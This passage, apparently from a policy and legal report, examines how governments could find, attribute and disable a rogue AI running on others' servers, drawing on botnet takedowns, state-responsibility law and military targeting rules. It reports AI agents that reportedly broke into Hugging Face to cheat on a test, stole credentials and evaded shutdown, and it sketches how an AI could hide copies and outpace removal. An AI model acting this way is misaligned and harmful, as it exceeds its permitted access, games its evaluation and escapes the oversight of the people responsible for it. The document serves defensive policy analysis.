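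Deletion could also harm the owner. PlugX has no legitimate use, but the file that holds an open-weight model is the same whether a rogue AI or the owner's staff put it there. A command to delete every matching file would also destroy the staff's legitimate copies. The AI might also have stored its own records inside the owner's databases or taken over a program the business relies on. Officials could reduce the risk by first stopping the AI's processes and blocking its connections, then leaving permanent removal to the owner. That would be closer to the cautious approach in the Coreflood case, but it might leave a copy that could restart.

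### Why an AI would be harder to remove than a botnet

Most of these operations used the malware's own built-in features. Coreflood responded to a stop command, PlugX had a self-delete function, and the Exchange web shells accepted passwords that the FBI had discovered. Officials could spend weeks testing because the malware would not change unless its operators noticed.

Human operators adapt when they notice that their servers are being disabled. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a civil order against Trickbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used. Microsoft reported disabling 62 of the 69 servers it first identified, and said the operators then tried to bring 59 more online. Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one of those, but Trickbot kept operating into 2022.

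Some intruders return after a successful clean-up. In January 2024, the FBI removed the same Russian unit from hundreds of American routers. The Department of Justice warned that owners who reset a router without changing its default password would leave it open to reinfection. By the April 2026 operation, the unit was in routers made by a different company. Reinfection may also have limited the SocGholish clean-up. The FBI lists 1,509 SocGholish sites as still active between April and July, although some of that period came before the clean-up.

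An AI could respond faster than either group. It might notice that one copy had disappeared, work out how officials had got in and close that route on every other machine. Acting over months, as officials did under the nine PlugX warrants, would be far too slow. Defenders would need to act against all the known copies almost simultaneously, as they tried to do with Gameover Zeus, and would have much less time to test for harmful side effects.

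A capable AI would be easier to find than botnet malware in some ways. It needs large files and powerful chips, so it can't run on an ordinary home router as the malware can. Fewer machines could run it, and their owners might notice the electricity use or slow performance.

### Objections from civil-liberties groups

When officials remove malware remotely, they enter the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. During the Coreflood operation, Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the government couldn't be sure what would happen to other people's machines and might break an important one. He was criticising a simple stop command, and the later operations were more intrusive.

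Opposition grew when the Rule 41 amendment came up for approval. Google argued that such a large change raised constitutional and diplomatic questions that Congress should decide. Senator Ron Wyden warned that one judge could authorise the hacking of a million computers, many of them belonging to people who were already victims. Congress could have blocked the amendment but did not vote on it before it took effect on 1 December 2016.

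The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed only which judge could hear an application. Investigators still needed probable cause and could not use any technique the law had previously forbidden. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the department's criminal division, also argued that any risk to victims had to be weighed against the harm botnets were already doing to them.

Her point about harm is persuasive for Coreflood, which was stealing bank passwords. The argument about judges is accurate but omits that a single nationwide warrant makes mass searches practical, which they would not be if they required 94 separate warrants. The committee that drafted the amendment also left open how specifically the Constitution requires such a warrant to describe each computer.

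Another difficulty is that the judge hears only from the government. The computers' owners usually learn of the search afterwards, if at all, because Rule 41 requires only reasonable efforts to tell them. They can ask a court to return their property, but this doesn't help much if their complaint is that a deletion damaged a server.

These objections would carry more weight with an AI. In the router operation, officials could promise not to read users' content because they only needed to change a few settings. They might have to examine a company's documents to find an AI that had hidden its files among them. The judge could limit what officials may keep and require a technical expert to review the removal method first. The review might take only a few hours if officials had prepared and tested their tools before the emergency.

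## International law when the attacker is not a state or a person

A government that finds copies of a rogue AI on servers in another country can ask that country to remove them or to let foreign officials help. If the country refuses, doesn't answer or can't remove them, entering the servers without its consent may violate its sovereignty, and the government needs a legal justification. States developed most of the available justifications for disputes with one another, so the strongest ones usually depend on showing that another state is responsible.

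### When conduct counts as a state's own

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, explains that the articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat their attribution rules as binding custom.

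Under Article 4, anything a state organ, such as an army, ministry or intelligence agency, does in its official capacity is the state's conduct. Under Article 7, this is true even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. A military officer who uses official systems to disable a foreign power grid without permission therefore makes his state responsible. If he uses his access purely to enrich himself, he acts as a private person and the state is not responsible.

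Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Funding hackers, giving them tools or sheltering them is not enough to make the state responsible for what they do. If people acting on a state's instructions go beyond them, the state is generally not responsible for the excess, though it is responsible when its own organs exceed their instructions.

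Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran.

Courts have disagreed about how much control makes private conduct a state's own. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that this did not make the contras' abuses American conduct, because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The court applied the same test in its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment and found that the Srebrenica massacre was not Serbia's conduct, although Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces and had failed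 in its separate duty to prevent genocide.

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in the Tadić case of 1999. It required only that a state have "overall control" of an organised armed group, which means supporting the group and helping to coordinate or plan its military activity, but not necessarily directing each operation. Some lawyers think this test suits cyberattacks better, because states often hide behind informal proxies. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed, and note that a loose collection of hackers might not be organised enough to meet the test anyway.

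### Three escaped AIs

Suppose an AI escapes from a military cyber command and breaks into foreign hospitals. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) both consider autonomous systems that a state's own organ uses. Both argue that Article 4 applies whether a person or a machine carried out the individual act, so the state can't escape responsibility by saying that the AI chose the target.

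This is convincing for a system that a state has deliberately deployed, but an escaped system is a harder case. The AI is not a state organ, and the agency's own conduct might consist only of building it, testing it and guarding it badly. Whether that breaches international law depends on the obligation. The most important is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force against other states. Most scholars think a state breaks this rule only if it intends to use force. Buchan (2026) disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* and would ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the forcible effects.

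Under Buchan's test, a state that launches an AI without reasonable confidence in how it will behave is responsible for the resulting force, even if the AI develops an ability to attack that nobody gave it. He also holds a state responsible if it plants software in a nuclear facility and a technician there accidentally releases it onto the internet. Buchan is arguing for one reading of unsettled law. If courts accepted that reading, a state could hardly claim, after the incidents of July 2026, that an escape was unforeseeable.

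One of those incidents involved a state body, the UK AI Security Institute. Its tests, including the one in which an agent targeted myNetwork, were presumably British conduct under Article 4. It is less clear that Britain breached an obligation to another state, because the maintainer rejected the malicious update and the British government has argued since 2018 that cyber activity does not break international law merely by infringing another state's sovereignty.

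When a private laboratory's AI carries out an attack, the laboratory's government is normally not responsible for the attack itself. Nothing public suggests that American officials instructed OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. It is especially hard to imagine that officials had effective control of the operation, since OpenAI itself did not. The overall control test would apply only if a court were willing to treat a research company as an organised armed group.

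One exception is Article 5, under which a private body's acts count as the state's if the law empowers it to exercise governmental authority and it acts in that capacity. This might apply to the American companies that are now allowed to break into foreign crime groups' systems with federal approval. If one of their AI tools strayed from an approved operation, the United States might be responsible, because Article 7 also covers such bodies when they exceed their authority. Another exception is Article 11, under which a government could adopt an escaped AI's conduct as its own, perhaps by using its cyber forces to protect the AI from attempts to stop it.

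If nobody can trace the AI's developer, a defender can't apply any of these rules. The AI may have come from a state agency, but the defender has no way to show it. The only state the defender can identify may be the one where the AI's servers are.

### What each response requires

| Response | What the acting state must show | Does the attack have to be another state's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action with the host state | The host state's consent | No |
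| Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats | Nothing, legally | No |
| Countermeasures | That the target state has broken an obligation | Yes, unless the state broke a duty to stop the attack |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril, and no other way to avert it | No |
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Lawyers disagree |
| Security Council measures | Enough votes, and no veto by a permanent member | No |

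Countermeasures depend most heavily on attribution. An injured state may take them only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make it meet its obligations. They must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must first call on the other to stop or repair the wrong, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that blames the wrong country does so at its own risk.

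Countermeasures are meant to pressure a state into meeting its legal obligations, a purpose that fits a rogue AI badly. A government under pressure can call off its hackers, but not an AI it no longer controls. Countermeasures could still push the government to seize servers, hand over logs or admit foreign investigators.

### The duty to stop harm from one's territory

A defender may be able to take countermeasures without knowing who built the AI. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, a duty lawyers call due diligence.

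With an AI, the defender would have to show where the machines were, that the host government knew about them and that it could reasonably have acted. A diplomatic note listing the servers' addresses would help to show that the government knew. If the government then did nothing, the defender could take countermeasures over that failure. But a government that tried its best and failed would not have broken the duty, so this route helps least against AIs in countries with few technical experts.

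States also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Chen and colleagues disagree with each other on related questions of proof, and only their report's European team states that a country must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its networks. A UN group of government experts included a similar commitment in its 2015 report, but as a voluntary norm. Britain argued in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a binding rule.

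### Necessity without a culprit

The plea of necessity seems to fit a runaway AI best. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The peril can be a natural disaster. *Beyond Self-Defense & Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) quotes Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann, who write that "the question is not who or what caused the situation" but what will avert the danger.

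Several governments accept that necessity can justify a state's response to a cyberattack. *Plea of necessity*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, collects their positions. Germany says that a state may invoke necessity before it has clearly established where an attack came from, though it should keep trying to find out. The Netherlands says that a state need not determine the precise origin of the damage or whether another state is responsible. It suggests that losing virtually the entire internet could be serious enough to invoke necessity, even without physical damage. Norway would sometimes allow an injured state to disrupt an attack running through a third country's infrastructure, even if this violated that country's sovereignty.

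Suppose an AI on foreign servers is about to shut down a neighbouring country's power grid, and the host government can't be reached. A short operation to disable those servers could well be lawful on a plea of necessity, but the conditions are strict, and Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely. The operation must be the only way to prevent the attack, so it isn't justified if the host government offers timely help. It also must not seriously impair the essential interests of the states to which the breached obligation is owed, or of the international community. The nuclear pulses and global internet shutdown that Vermeer considers would almost certainly fail this second condition.

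Timing is a problem here, as it is with court orders. An AI that is quietly gathering computing power may not yet pose a grave and imminent peril, and by the time the peril is obvious, a small operation may no longer be enough.

A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The country whose agency lost control of the AI may therefore be the only one that can't use this defence, even if it knows the most about how to disable the AI. It is much less clear whether a government contributes by failing to regulate a private laboratory. A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation, which seems fair when the damaged servers belong to people who did nothing wrong.

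It is doubtful whether necessity can ever justify force. Under the articles, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a fundamental rule that allows no exceptions, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among these norms. A government relying on necessity would have a much stronger legal case for switching servers off remotely than for bombing them.

### Self-defence against attackers that are not states

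Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against" a member state. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. An AI's theft of computing power would not qualify, but its killing of many hospital patients might.

Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, the ICJ described the right of self-defence as applying to an armed attack "by one State against another State". The court found Article 51 irrelevant, noting that Israel had not blamed a foreign state for the attacks and that the threat came from territory Israel itself controlled. The second point makes the opinion harder to apply elsewhere. Three judges criticised the court's reasoning, partly because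 the words it relied on do not appear in Article 51. In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the court declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

State practice had already begun to change. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed a resolution recognising the right of self-defence, but did not blame any state. The United States then attacked al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, along with the Taliban government that sheltered it. Those who think the right covers attacks by non-state groups see this as a turning point. Sceptics reply that the Taliban's involvement makes it a poor precedent for attackers with no state behind them.

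In 2014, the United States told the UN that it could strike the Islamic State group in Syria because the Syrian government was "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. Several allies made similar claims. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks had proposed in 2012 that a state relying on this doctrine should normally seek the host's consent first, then ask it to deal with the threat and give it time to do so. Critics such as the legal scholar Olivier Corten argue that too few states have clearly accepted the doctrine to make it law. Brazil and Mexico have also objected to broad readings of Article 51 of the UN Charter. Critics also worry that, in practice, the attacking state decides for itself whether the host, which is usually weaker, has done enough.

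That worry would be greater with an AI. OpenAI took nine days to find the last running copy of its research model on its own hardware, so a government given 48 hours to clear every server in its country would probably fail. If failing counted as being "unable", the doctrine would allow strikes on almost any country where an attacking AI was running, including countries that were doing their best to help.

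### Whether an AI can commit an armed attack

The non-state attackers in this debate have all been groups of people. An AI has no legal personality, and Article 8 of the Commission's articles refers only to a "person or group of persons". The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* regards autonomous cyber capabilities as tools that people use to produce effects. If so, an AI that nobody is using may be more like a natural hazard than an armed attacker, and a state threatened by it would have to rely on necessity.

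An AI's lack of legal personality probably does not prevent it from counting as an attacker, since al-Qaeda was not a legal person under international law either. Intent is a more serious obstacle, because many of the scholars Buchan discusses think that force requires hostile intent towards the target state. A court would have to decide whether an AI's goals can amount to such intent. The July agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test and apparently had no interest in the United States as a country. Buchan avoids this problem by looking at effects and foreseeability, but he is asking when a state is responsible for its AI, not whether an AI can itself be an attacker.

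No court has considered whether a state may use force in self-defence against an attack by an AI. If an AI killed hundreds of people, the victims' government would very likely claim self-defence, and it would have a respectable argument based on the wording of Article 51 of the UN Charter. Other governments might accept a strike on an isolated data centre more readily than one that killed the host state's citizens. The AI's attack would still have to be under way or imminent, and the force used in response would have to be necessary and proportionate.

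The Security Council could avoid deciding whether an AI can attack a country, because it can act against any "threat to the peace" without identifying an attacker. In 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. The Council could authorise states to disable an AI's servers anywhere. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, and one of them might suspect the others of exaggerating the danger to gain access to its data centres.

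### How much proof a state needs

The Commission deliberately left evidence out of its articles, and no other rule sets a single standard of proof. The ICJ has tended to require more certainty for graver accusations, but it has never defined a scale.

| Case | Accusation | What the ICJ decided about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Albania knew about the mines | It could infer this from indirect evidence if there was no room for reasonable doubt |
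| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Yugoslavia laid the mines with Albania's help | The evidence fell short of the certainty that so grave a charge requires |
| Oil Platforms, 2003 | Iran laid the mine that damaged an American warship | The evidence was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", which was not enough |
| Bosnian Genocide, 2007 | Serbia was responsible for genocide | Charges this grave need "fully conclusive" evidence |

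In the Oil Platforms case, the United States had already destroyed the Iranian platforms by the time the International Court of Justice examined its evidence. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had not explained what standard of proof it was applying. A state acting in an emergency may therefore not learn how much proof it needed until years later.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, recommends that states act as reasonable states would in similar circumstances, and that they be more confident in their evidence before responding to graver alleged breaches. Chen and colleagues describe a sliding scale in which the required proof rises with the severity of the planned response. Their scale seems more sensible for a rogue AI. Even when the accusation is as grave as an attack on hospitals, a defender who only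 wants to disconnect one server for an hour shouldn't need the evidence that would justify an air strike.

Governments' statements are vague. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil says the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard. The UN expert group warned in its 2015 report that the fact that an operation appears to come from a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that country, and that states should substantiate their accusations. A successor group advised states in 2021 to consider an incident's technical features, scale and wider context, and to consult the other states involved.

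In the report by Chen and colleagues, the Chinese and European lawyers disagree about whether a state needs a certain level of evidence before it acts. The Europeans think that international law prescribes no standard of proof outside a courtroom, so a state may act on its own judgement but is liable if it turns out to be wrong. Under this view, a state that acted on a guess would have acted lawfully if the guess was correct. The Chinese lawyers think that the state must also have met some threshold of evidence before it acted, even if nobody can define that threshold precisely.

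They also disagree about evidence that a state obtains by hacking. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a government secretly enters computers in an uncooperative country because it fears that officials there will destroy the evidence. The Chinese team would generally not let a state base a public accusation on material it had gathered unlawfully. The Europeans would, if the accusation was correct, but would hold the state separately responsible for the break-in. Britain did something similar when it swept the Corfu Channel without Albania's permission after its ships hit the mines. The ICJ condemned the operation but used the evidence from it.

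The best evidence about a rogue AI may be the files on the machine it is using, so a defender who needs permission to look at them could have trouble proving that the machine is dangerous.

### A proposal for three separate findings

Malik and colleagues divide attribution into three findings, none of which proves the others. The technical finding identifies the state whose system carried out an operation. The operational finding identifies the unit or commander who deployed it, based on a record of the authorisation. The command finding establishes that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use.

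Separating the findings is useful because governments often make a single accusation that mixes solid forensic evidence with guesses about who gave the order. Separate findings would force them to show which parts they can support. In the July incident, the technical finding would be that the agents were OpenAI's, and the operational finding would be that OpenAI's staff had started the test. The command finding would depend on whether managers should have known from the warnings in June and early July what the agents might do.

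The framework is less useful as a test that a defender must pass before acting. Malik and colleagues apply it to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon (a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure), all of which the public record links to states. None satisfies the operational or the command finding. American prosecutors named six Russian officers and their unit over NotPetya, but the deployment still counts as undocumented under the framework because no authorisation record has surfaced. Under Article 4, showing that the officers were acting for the state would be enough.

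The command finding comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, and concerns the guilt of individual commanders. A state can be responsible for an attack even if no commander is guilty of a crime. Requiring all three findings before countermeasures would let states protect themselves by keeping evidence secret.

The cases are also weak tests for AI. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread by fixed rules, and Microsoft has described Volt Typhoon's intruders as working by hand at the keyboard. The framework assumes that some state deployed the system, so it is of little use when an AI has no traceable developer. Malik and colleagues say they are not trying to improve standards of evidence. They mainly propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon, which could at least create a record for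 later investigators.

In the companion paper, Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that could leave victims of an AI's escape worse off. A state would be responsible for harm its system caused "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", but an escaped AI is by definition outside those parameters. Existing law holds states responsible even when their organs exceed their authority, and a treaty that dropped this principle for machines would fail to cover harm caused by a rogue AI. Nayak and colleagues also take attribution as given and acknowledge that someone still has to write an evidentiary standard.

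### If the July agents had been Chinese

These rules are relevant to the international crisis that Schneier predicted would have followed if the July agents had been Chinese. Suppose American officials had learned on 16 July that the agents were running on a Chinese company's model, and the company had said nothing.

They could not have treated the attack as an act of the Chinese state. Because the company would be private, Article 8 would require evidence that Chinese officials had instructed it to attack or had controlled the operation. Laws that oblige Chinese companies to help the intelligence services would show only that Beijing could have given an order. If the model's weights were public, investigators would also have to rule out an operator in some other country.

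The United States could not claim self-defence, because the agents stole credentials and read five customer datasets but caused no deaths or large-scale damage. It could not plead necessity on these facts either, especially since Hugging Face had already cut the agents off. It could take countermeasures only if it could show that China had broken an obligation, for example by ignoring a request to stop agents still attacking from Chinese territory. The United States would then be relying on a duty that is not clearly binding in cyberspace.

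American officials could still expel diplomats, restrict visas or tighten controls on chip exports, as long as they broke no treaty. International law doesn't require proof for any of these steps, so the crisis Schneier predicts could easily happen without any finding that China was responsible. China could respond in the same way, and each government might believe that the other had started it.

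The quickest solution would be for the company to publish its records, as OpenAI eventually did. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI and the independent investigators both released Chinese translations of their reports on 26 August. That was more than six weeks after the attack ended, which would be a long time for two nuclear powers to wait for an explanation.

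## Positive identification in military targeting

A government that has the right to use force still has to decide what to hit. Military rules for making that decision are useful here because they seldom require an attacker's name. Positive identification means establishing with reasonable certainty that a proposed target is one the law allows soldiers to attack. A gunner who sees a tank firing at her unit doesn't need to know who is driving it or who sent it.

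The Just Security article *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* makes a similar point about strikes on named terrorists. If everyone in a group is an enemy fighter, the law of war lets a commander attack it even if the leader he is looking for may not be there. Requiring the leader's presence is a policy choice.

### From detection to the final check

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five questions for American planners. Have they positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method reduce the harm? How many civilians would probably be killed or injured? Is the expected harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

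The table puts these questions into the usual order of a strike, adding detection at the start and a recheck at the end.

| Step | A suspected missile launcher | A server suspected of running a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A drone films a lorry under some trees | Monitoring flags unexplained traffic |
| Identify | Analysts make out launch rails | Investigators find the AI's files and running programs |
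| Confirm its status | The lorry belongs to enemy forces or is preparing to fire | The server is taking part in an attack |
| Estimate civilian harm | Families live within the blast radius | Other services depend on the same machine |
| Obtain approval | A commander with enough authority accepts the risk | A judge, provider or official with enough authority agrees |
| Recheck | A bus may have stopped beside the lorry | The AI may have moved, or the address may have passed to another customer |

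The 2015 instruction also covers "virtual" targets, which planners can identify by features such as an internet address, though they should find the physical machines if feasible. Distance does not reliably predict side effects on a network, because a computer a thousand miles away may be only one link from the target or run similar code. In 2015, the American military had no joint method for estimating this kind of harm.

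### Who the target is and what it is doing

American forces outside the United States operate under the Standing Rules of Engagement, which date from 2005. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, reprints the unclassified parts. The rules allow soldiers to use force on two grounds.

The first is status. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, soldiers may attack its members without waiting for a threatening act, unless those members are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight. The soldiers must still identify their targets as members of that force.

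The second ground is conduct, either a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Soldiers may respond to either without knowing who the attacker is. They should give a warning if time allows. They may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than a decisive response requires, and only while the threat continues.

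Warnings can also help soldiers judge intent. At a checkpoint, they may use signs, barriers, loudspeakers and warning shots to slow an approaching car, and the driver's reaction is evidence of his intent. A valid shutdown command could test a suspicious program in a similar way. But a driver who speeds up may only be frightened, and a program that restarts after a shutdown command may be ordinary software designed to recover from crashes.

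The fuller, heavily redacted text that the Department of Defense (2023) released shows how the rules treat unidentified attackers in other settings. Before firing on an aircraft, pilots should consider whether its crew is lost, in distress or no longer in control, and whether the aircraft is derelict. The section on information operations lists "actions to identify the source of the hostile act" alongside temporary and minimal interference with intermediary systems. This suggests that forces may start defending a network before attributing the attack, though the redactions hide most of the conditions.

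A rogue AI's conduct seems a better basis for acting against it than a declaration that it is hostile. The definition of a declared hostile force covers civilian, paramilitary and military forces and terrorists, so a government would have to stretch it to include software. Declaring a whole model hostile would be too broad, since it would cover copies doing lawful work.

### Doubt about civilian status

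Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, sets the main rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is being used for military action must presume that it isn't. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't.

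The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. In 2015, the first edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Its drafters worried that a presumption could increase the danger to civilians, presumably by encouraging fighters to pose as them. The department changed its position in 2023. The new text, quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* on West Point's Articles of War blog, requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

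The revision's practical effect is less clear. Articles of War also published a sceptical post pointing out that the joint targeting doctrine cited by a defender of the revision does not contain the words "presume" or "presumption". The Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act at "the speed of relevance", based on good-faith assessments.

A rented server in a commercial data centre is normally a civilian object, so an army bound by the presumption would need evidence about that particular server before attacking it. A rogue AI would also have a reason to hide among civilian services, which is the kind of concealment the drafters worried about.

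### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

An older version of the Joint Chiefs' methodology defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that an object is a legitimate military target. The 2015 glossary drops those words and leaves regional commands to set their own requirements.

President Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones was stricter. It required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. President Trump's first administration reportedly lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but generally kept the one for civilian harm. President Biden restored the stricter standard in 2022.

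Neither phrase corresponds to a fixed probability. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. Just Security describes a sliding scale, on which a soldier under fire needs much less certainty than senior officials with good intelligence, several chances to strike and no threat to their own troops. Those officials may legally need something close to near certainty, regardless of the term used in their policy. On this view, a government that had watched a dormant AI for two weeks should have to be more certain before acting than a hospital whose systems are failing.

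The second Trump administration reportedly loosened the rules again in early 2025, and the standard of certainty it now applies outside war zones does not seem to be public. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which draws on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reports that the administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of targets and ended a programme for reducing civilian harm. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that part of the programme may return.

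The Pentagon has also turned to AI for some of this work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians when they do. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the official count of civilian deaths for 2025 excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific.

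### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were attacking a government intelligence building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The gunship had taken off early for an emergency, without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites, and its data link then failed. After an apparent missile attack, it circled farther from the city, which made its targeting system less accurate. When the crew entered the correct coordinates for the intelligence building, the system pointed them to an empty field. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had been given, and chose the hospital.

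The crew had probably watched the hospital for less than an hour and had seen no hostile activity there. When the aircraft moved closer, its system pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. They gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates shortly before firing. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list but did not notice the match. Staff from Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned the military during the attack, but the gunship kept firing. It fired for about half an hour in all. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges against them.

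### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. Commanders believed the driver worked for the Islamic State and was about to attack the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, in fact worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

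As many as six drones had followed the car for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack using a white Corolla, a common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi had stopped near a building that analysts associated with the Islamic State. They thought the containers he loaded held explosives, but it was probably water. The general in charge, Kenneth McKenzie, later said that the military had struck in self-defence on the basis of reasonable certainty. The military publicly admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike.

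Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended having someone in the strike cell challenge the team's assumptions.

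The two failures call for different remedies. In Kunduz, checking the coordinates against the no-strike list could have saved the hospital. In Kabul, the team had hours of video but misread it, so watching longer might only have made them more confident. The Kabul case seems more relevant to identifying a rogue AI, because ordinary automated software also copies files, opens connections and restarts itself.

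### A rule based on an AI's conduct

No government appears to have published a rule of this kind for rogue AI. One modelled on the hostile-act rule might read as follows:

1. A defender may act without knowing who built or released an AI if it is reasonably certain that a particular running program has broken into a computer, copied itself without permission, disabled monitoring or evaded a valid shutdown order.
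2. The defender first asks the machine's owner, and the developers and testing bodies most likely to be involved, whether they authorised the conduct. If serious harm is imminent, it may act while it waits for answers.
3. The defender finds out what else depends on the machine and checks it against a list of protected services.
4. The defender uses the mildest measure likely to work, starts with measures it can undo, and saves the evidence.
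5. Someone who did not make the original identification tries to disprove it, and the defender checks the target again just before acting.

This rule would not replace a warrant, a contract or any other legal authority. It covers more conduct than the military rule, since it includes copying a file, which is not a use of force. Copying alone should therefore justify only mild measures, such as blocking a program's connections. Physical force would still require an attack grave enough to justify it under international law.

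The rule still requires some attribution. A soldier can see that a tank is firing, but a defender may not be able to tell from logs whether anyone gave a program permission to copy itself. The defender may have to find the person who could have given it, which is why the second step matters so much and is also the most likely to cause delay.

### A copy on a hospital server

Suppose investigators find a copy of a rogue AI on a server that also holds a hospital's medication records. They match its files to copies on other hacked machines and see it sending attack commands. This evidence meets the conduct requirement, but the hospital is a victim and its patients need the records.

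Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy loses its protection only after a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Here, the defender should warn the hospital's managers by telephone, since the AI may be reading their email. The defender could block the server's outside connections, leave the records available inside the building and help staff move them to a clean machine before removing the AI. Cutting the building's power would fail the fourth step, and bombing it would be indefensible when blocking the server's connections could stop the attack.

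The choice would be harder if the hospital needed the same outside connection to reach an ambulance service. The defender could block only the addresses the AI was using, but the AI might switch to others. If the AI were only storing a dormant copy, the defender could wait for the hospital to arrange a backup connection.

### A security test that looks like an attack

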